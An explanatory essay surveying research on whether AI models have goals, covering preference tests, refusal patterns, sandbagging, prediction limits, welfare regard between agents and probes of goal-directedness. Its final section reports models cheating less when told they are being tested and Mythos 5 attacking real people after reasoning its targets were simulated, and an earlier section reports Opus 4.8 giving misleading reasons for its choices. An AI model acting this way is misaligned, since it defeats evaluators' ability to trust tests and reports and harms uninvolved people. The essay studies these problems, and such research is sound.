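When a language model accepts losing bets for play money, that is weak evidence about its goals. Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can act only by influencing which word comes next. This person might have coherent aims and still accept the losing bets because they don't care about play money. Goldstein doesn't claim that such a person exists, but the example shows that losses in a game count against a system's coherence only if the system cares about winning.

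### What high and low scores support

A high score is a good reason to expect more choices of the same kind. If GPT-5.6 Sol has maximized expected value in dozens of versions of a small gamble, it will probably do so in the next one. The score is much weaker evidence that the model wants the tokens, because someone solving the same problem in an exam would also choose consistently without wanting to own any tokens. We would learn more from seeing whether the model gives up something else, or gets around an obstacle, to obtain tokens that nobody asked it to collect.

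A low score shows that no single ranking of the experimenters' outcomes fits the model's choices. The model may still have a goal, because it may care about something the experimenters didn't include. Opus 5's switching point depends on the order of the options, which probably reflects a quirk. Its choices also depend on who gets the tokens and on how much freedom an AI system would gain, which could reflect something it cares about.

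Checking which departures persist when the scenario is reworded can partly separate these. Mikaelson and colleagues presented the options in the autonomy scenario in both orders, so Opus 5's overall caution there can't come from order alone. But the gamble's low outcome in that scenario follows from errors that trigger a safety review, and that wording might be enough to put the model off. A further test could offer the same numbers of unreviewed decisions without mentioning errors or a review. If Opus 5 then took the gamble, its earlier caution would look like a response to the mention of errors. If it still refused, the claim that it cares about oversight would be more credible.

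## Do measured preferences predict action, and does looking inside add anything?

If a model has preferences of its own, they should affect what it does even when nobody is asking it to rank anything. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the preferences of five leading models and tested whether those preferences affected other work the models did in separate sessions. Every model's advice reflected its preferences, but the preferences had little or no detectable effect on how well it did its tasks.

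### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama and colleagues asked each model which of two entities it would prefer a user to donate to. They covered all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities, five times per pair, and turned the answers into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Separately, they had each model rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The rankings also weren't arbitrary lists, since the models could put the entities in alphabetical order when asked, and that order was unrelated to their preferences.

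The models then did several kinds of work involving the same entities, without any instruction to act on their preferences.

| What the model did | Relation to its preferences |
|---|---|
| advised a user which of two entities to donate to | correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| divided $100,000 among 36 entities | correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| refused to give donation advice | more often for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
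| answered reading questions to win money for an entity | slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, slightly less in one, no clear relation in two |
| refused to answer the reading questions | more often for less-preferred entities in one model, less often in one, no clear relation in one; two models never refused |
| did multi-step tasks to win money for an entity | no significant difference in any model |

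The donation advice is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. A model that answered both by recalling how favorably its training text describes each entity would produce the same result. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

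The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to express anything by refusing. When a model declined to choose, the researchers repeated the question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. The models took more attempts to choose when the pair included an entity they ranked low. When they ranked both low, the number of attempts rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

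The stated reasons for refusing changed too. When three of the models refused to advise on the entities they liked most, they called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of cases. For the entities they liked least, they did so in only 51% to 61% of cases, and they more often said they had to stay neutral. A user who receives one of these refusals can't tell that the model would have answered more readily about a different entity.

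Slama and colleagues took the reading questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that the user was in a competition and that correct answers would send prize money to a named entity. The best-documented effect was tiny. One model answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred ones, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

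In the multi-step tasks, the models could use a command line, run programs and search the web. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Because these runs are expensive, the researchers compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities.

They warn that this comparison could have missed small effects, and a rough calculation supports this. On Cybench, each group had 400 runs (16 tasks × five entities × five attempts). If a model solves about 80% of the tasks, chance alone will often produce a gap of 3 percentage points between the groups, which is five times the gap on the BoolQ reading questions. So the result is evidence against large effects on this kind of work, but the comparison could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

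Slama and colleagues wanted to know whether models might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they can. A model can sandbag to serve a goal only if its preferences affect its work. The researchers found little such effect and offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may overpower the preferences when a user needs something done, in which case the preferences could matter more in a model with less of that training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text, which produce a steady ranking but don't lead the model to work harder for anything in it.

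The researchers think their results mostly reflect learned associations. They also kept written reasoning to a minimum, so they tested the models' automatic responses rather than their plans. A model that answers a reading question immediately has little opportunity to try harder for a cause it prefers. Longer tasks with reasoning would give it more opportunity, but those tasks have the least evidence.

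A model's preferences can also look different when the outcome depends on someone else's choices. Psychologists and economists often measure how much people care about others with a series of one-off decisions, and experiments show that people's answers correlate with their behavior in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether this holds for language models. Every model seemed to care a lot about environmental outcomes in the one-off decisions. From the games, the researchers inferred a much lower weight on the environment and less concern for the other player's payoff. A forecast based only on the one-off decisions would have overestimated how generously the models played.

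### Two internal models and one record

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not be able to predict from its past behavior what it will do in a new situation, because its choices also depend on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much we can still predict. It makes generous assumptions for the observer, namely that the system always takes the option it believes is best, that the observer knows the system's goal, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of each option in its usual environment.

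Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and tries to get the best average result, which depends partly on the patient's blood pressure. Its developers now want to use it on patients who also take a drug that always brings blood pressure to a good level. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

Patients fall into five equally common kinds, but nobody can see which kind a patient is. In the table, 1 is a good result and 0 is a bad one, and the result for treatment A is listed before the result for treatment B. The last two columns show what the AI would expect under two internal models of how the body works.

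| Kind of patient | Blood pressure already good? | Usual results (A, B) | With the second drug, first model (A, B) | With the second drug, second model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | no | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | no | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | no | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

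Both internal models fit everything that has happened so far, because an AI with either one gives its usual patients treatment B. But when patients take the second drug, an AI with the first model will choose B, and an AI with the second will choose A. Observing more of the usual patients therefore can't show which model the AI has.

We can calculate how much the record leaves open. The second drug makes no difference to patients whose blood pressure is already good, who are 40% of the total. Among them, B gives good results to 40% of all patients and A to 20%, so B leads by 0.2. We know nothing about how the other 60% will respond. At one extreme, all of them do well on A and badly on B, and at the other extreme the reverse. So the AI may believe that B's lead over A is anywhere from

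$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$$

Bellot and colleagues express this as two worst cases. B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4, and A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.8. An observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's worst case were above zero, and neither is. Without any data, both worst cases would be −1, so watching the AI has narrowed the range somewhat, but not enough to predict its choice.

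The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an option. When there are only two possible results and the system learns nothing about the case before choosing, the observer can rule out option $d^*$ if and only if some other option $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(\text{good}, z) - P_{d^*}(\text{good}, z) > 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

where $z$ is the condition that the new situation imposes, in this case good blood pressure. The left side is how far $d$ leads in cases where that condition already held. The right side is the share of cases where it didn't. If 90% of the usual patients had good blood pressure and B still led by 0.2 among them, B's overall lead would have to be between 0.1 and 0.3, and we could predict that the AI will choose B. Prediction therefore works when the new condition was already common in the old environment, and gets worse as it becomes rarer.

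This problem is separate from inferring a system's reward, since here the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximize. Dropping the generous assumptions can only make prediction harder. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't infer from behavior alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

Testing the AI on a few patients who take the second drug would settle this case. Such a test isn't always possible, especially when a wrong choice in the new situation would be a disaster, so researchers would like another way to find out what a system believes and wants.

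### Kind behavior and its motives

Anthropic's research on how AI systems treat each other shows that behavior can be a poor guide to motive. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They put five models in seven settings where this disposition might appear. In one, the model manages another AI agent that receives abusive comments on its code, and the researchers record whether the manager comforts it. In another, a second agent can't work unless the model gives up some of its places in a queue for computing time.

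Claude Opus 4.8's behavior fit the definition 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other four models. The researchers call this "apparent" welfare regard because they have no strong evidence about what caused it.

Some of their findings are what we would expect if the concern were real. Opus 4.8 was much more likely to abandon its own task for a struggling agent when the agent's messages expressed more distress. It also monitored conversations between agents and could step in when one was abusing another, but the researchers told it that doing so would leave some number of other conversations unreviewed. In the three of six conversations where this number made a difference, it always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose toward 200. Raising the number is similar to offering the parcel robot a shorter corridor, and it shows that the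 behavior isn't an inflexible rule.

The effect of names is harder to reconcile with concern for the recipient. In one setting where Opus 4.8 could give resources to another agent, it did so 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when the agent was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The label had a clear effect, but the researchers found no significant effect of the agent's actual identity. Opus 4.8 rated the two models' abilities about equally, so a perceived difference in ability doesn't seem to explain the label's effect.

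Opus 4.8's explanations were misleading because they rarely mentioned the other agent's label, though summaries of its reasoning sometimes did. When the other agent was labeled as Claude, the usual explanation was that Opus 4.8 was sharing to maximize efficiency. When the agent had another label and Opus 4.8 kept the resources, the usual explanation was that it was focusing on its own task.

Cassel and colleagues list several other motives that would fit the behavior. Opus 4.8 might have a general aversion to text that sounds distressed, or be following human manners. Its training to help users might have spread to other agents, or it might regard other copies of Claude as part of itself. The motive matters for safety because developers sometimes use one model to monitor another. A monitor that cares about other models' welfare might shield them from shutdown, while one that merely dislikes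 distressed text would have no reason to protect a cheerful model.

Further experiments could separate some of these motives. One could let Opus 4.8 filter out the distressed messages without helping the agent that sends them. A model that was only averse to the text would use the filter, while a model that cared about the sender would have no reason to. The researchers suggest that examining a model's internal workings might also distinguish genuine from apparent regard, but they didn't do this.

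### Maps and plans inside a model

For some programs, reading the code is enough to tell whether they are goal-directed. The budget-splitting program's code, for example, shows that it never compares two bundles. Nobody can read a language model this way, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers, and researchers have to work out what those numbers represent.

Early attempts to measure goal-directedness in AI systems, such as the one by Xu and Rivera in 2024, relied on behavior and often compared a system's actions with the best ones for a proposed goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues made that comparison and also examined the model's internal states. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model received a grid as text, with every wall visible,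 and instructions to reach a goal square by moving one square at a time.

About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids (7 by 7), and about 79% were on the largest (15 by 15). The researchers then changed the grids in four ways that left the task equally difficult: mirroring them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance.

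This suggests the model was responding to where the goal was, not to the layout of particular grids. The high share of optimal moves is probably better evidence for that than the four changes are. If goals lie in every direction equally often in the original grids, a model with a habit of going right will do better on some mirrored grids and worse on others, and the differences can cancel out. But such a model couldn't have made the optimal move 97% of the time.

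When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, the model collected it 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. We could also describe the behavior as a weak second goal of collecting keys. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could move the key farther away to see how many extra steps the model takes for it, or replace it with an object that works the same way but has an unfamiliar name. If the model ignored the renamed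 object, the association with the word would be the better explanation.

The researchers looked inside the model using probes, which are small programs trained to extract information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a probe to predict from the activations and a square's coordinates whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of the grid as the model seems to represent it.

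These maps were right about roughly 70% to 75% of the squares. They were imprecise about walls but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A simpler, linear probe got only 39% of the squares right on grids where the better probe got 76%, so the information was there but hard to extract.

The maps offer a way to separate bad planning from false beliefs, which behavior alone can't do. A model that makes a wrong move may be failing to pursue the goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is, like the mouse that runs toward an empty cheese wrapper. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

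However, the model's moves generally fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map, which is a problem if the map is supposed to show what the model believes. The researchers think this is because they forced each map to have a single position for the agent and for the goal, although the model's representation was spread over several squares. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. They may be right, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

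The researchers also trained probes to read the model's next ten moves all at once. The best probe identified the first move 41.5% of the time just before the model began to reason in writing and 66.5% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. But longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The maps became less accurate after the reasoning, falling from 75% to 60%. The model seems to shift from representing the whole grid to representing what it is about to do.

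### A goal or a description of the task

It isn't clear that any of this shows the model has a goal. The prompt included the goal square's location and an instruction to go there, so a model that understood the text would represent that location whatever it intended to do. The same probe might well have found the square if the instruction had been only to describe the grid, or to stay as far from the square as possible.

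Being able to read a system's plans doesn't settle whether it is goal-directed either. A machine that replays a fixed list of motor commands stores its next ten moves, and a probe could read them perfectly. A planner would differ in that its stored moves change in the right way when its information about the goal changes.

The researchers tried such an experiment, called activation patching. They replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place, and checked whether the model chose a different move. It did so only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect. So the probes show that the information is present, but the researchers haven't yet shown that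 the model uses it there to choose its moves. They describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

With probes, as with behavior, it is hard to tell which goal a system has. Somebody has to label the training examples, and in this study the labels were "agent", "goal", "wall" and "open". Every square labeled "goal" also contained a certain symbol and was the square mentioned in the prompt. A probe trained on those examples can't show which of these descriptions matters to the model, just as a grid in which all the cheese is yellow can't show whether a mouse wants cheese or yellow things.

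To distinguish between two descriptions of a system, an investigator using internal evidence still has to find situations where the descriptions make different predictions, as she would with behavior. But internal evidence has some advantages. She can see how the model represents a situation before it acts, which is useful if the action would be dangerous. She can also change a representation directly, and if the system then pursues the changed goal by new routes, she has much better evidence than any record of choices could give her. The patching experiments are a first step toward this, although they changed the goal's location and not what the model was trying to do.

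### When a model suspects a test

All these inferences depend on a system behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, but a system that recognizes the test may behave differently. Suppose one system would break a rule in half of all real cases and another never would. If neither can recognize a test, ten clean runs are 1,024 times as likely to come from the second system as from the first. If the first recognizes every test and behaves well in it, both will produce ten clean runs, and we can't use the runs to tell which system we have.

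Some current models do change their behavior this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an environment built to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and the author calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, so its low rate with the added statement would have been a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

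Most models don't get such a line, and an investigator can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test, so she may have to find out for herself. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Internal evidence can help here. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed records of its behavior in tests, and a judge scored how strongly those states connected a suspicion of being tested to something the model did. In 43% of the records, the score indicated a connection to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed those choices, or by how much. Without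 that information, we can't correct for the effect, even though we know it makes many of the results less informative than they look.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior may be for the tester's benefit, but its bad behavior is harder to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the evaluation, the model often reasoned, invalidly, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

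Someone who had only asked Mythos 5 about the harm would have expected it to hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model concludes in its reasoning that nothing is real. A model that concludes for poor reasons that it is in a simulation could reach the same conclusion outside one.
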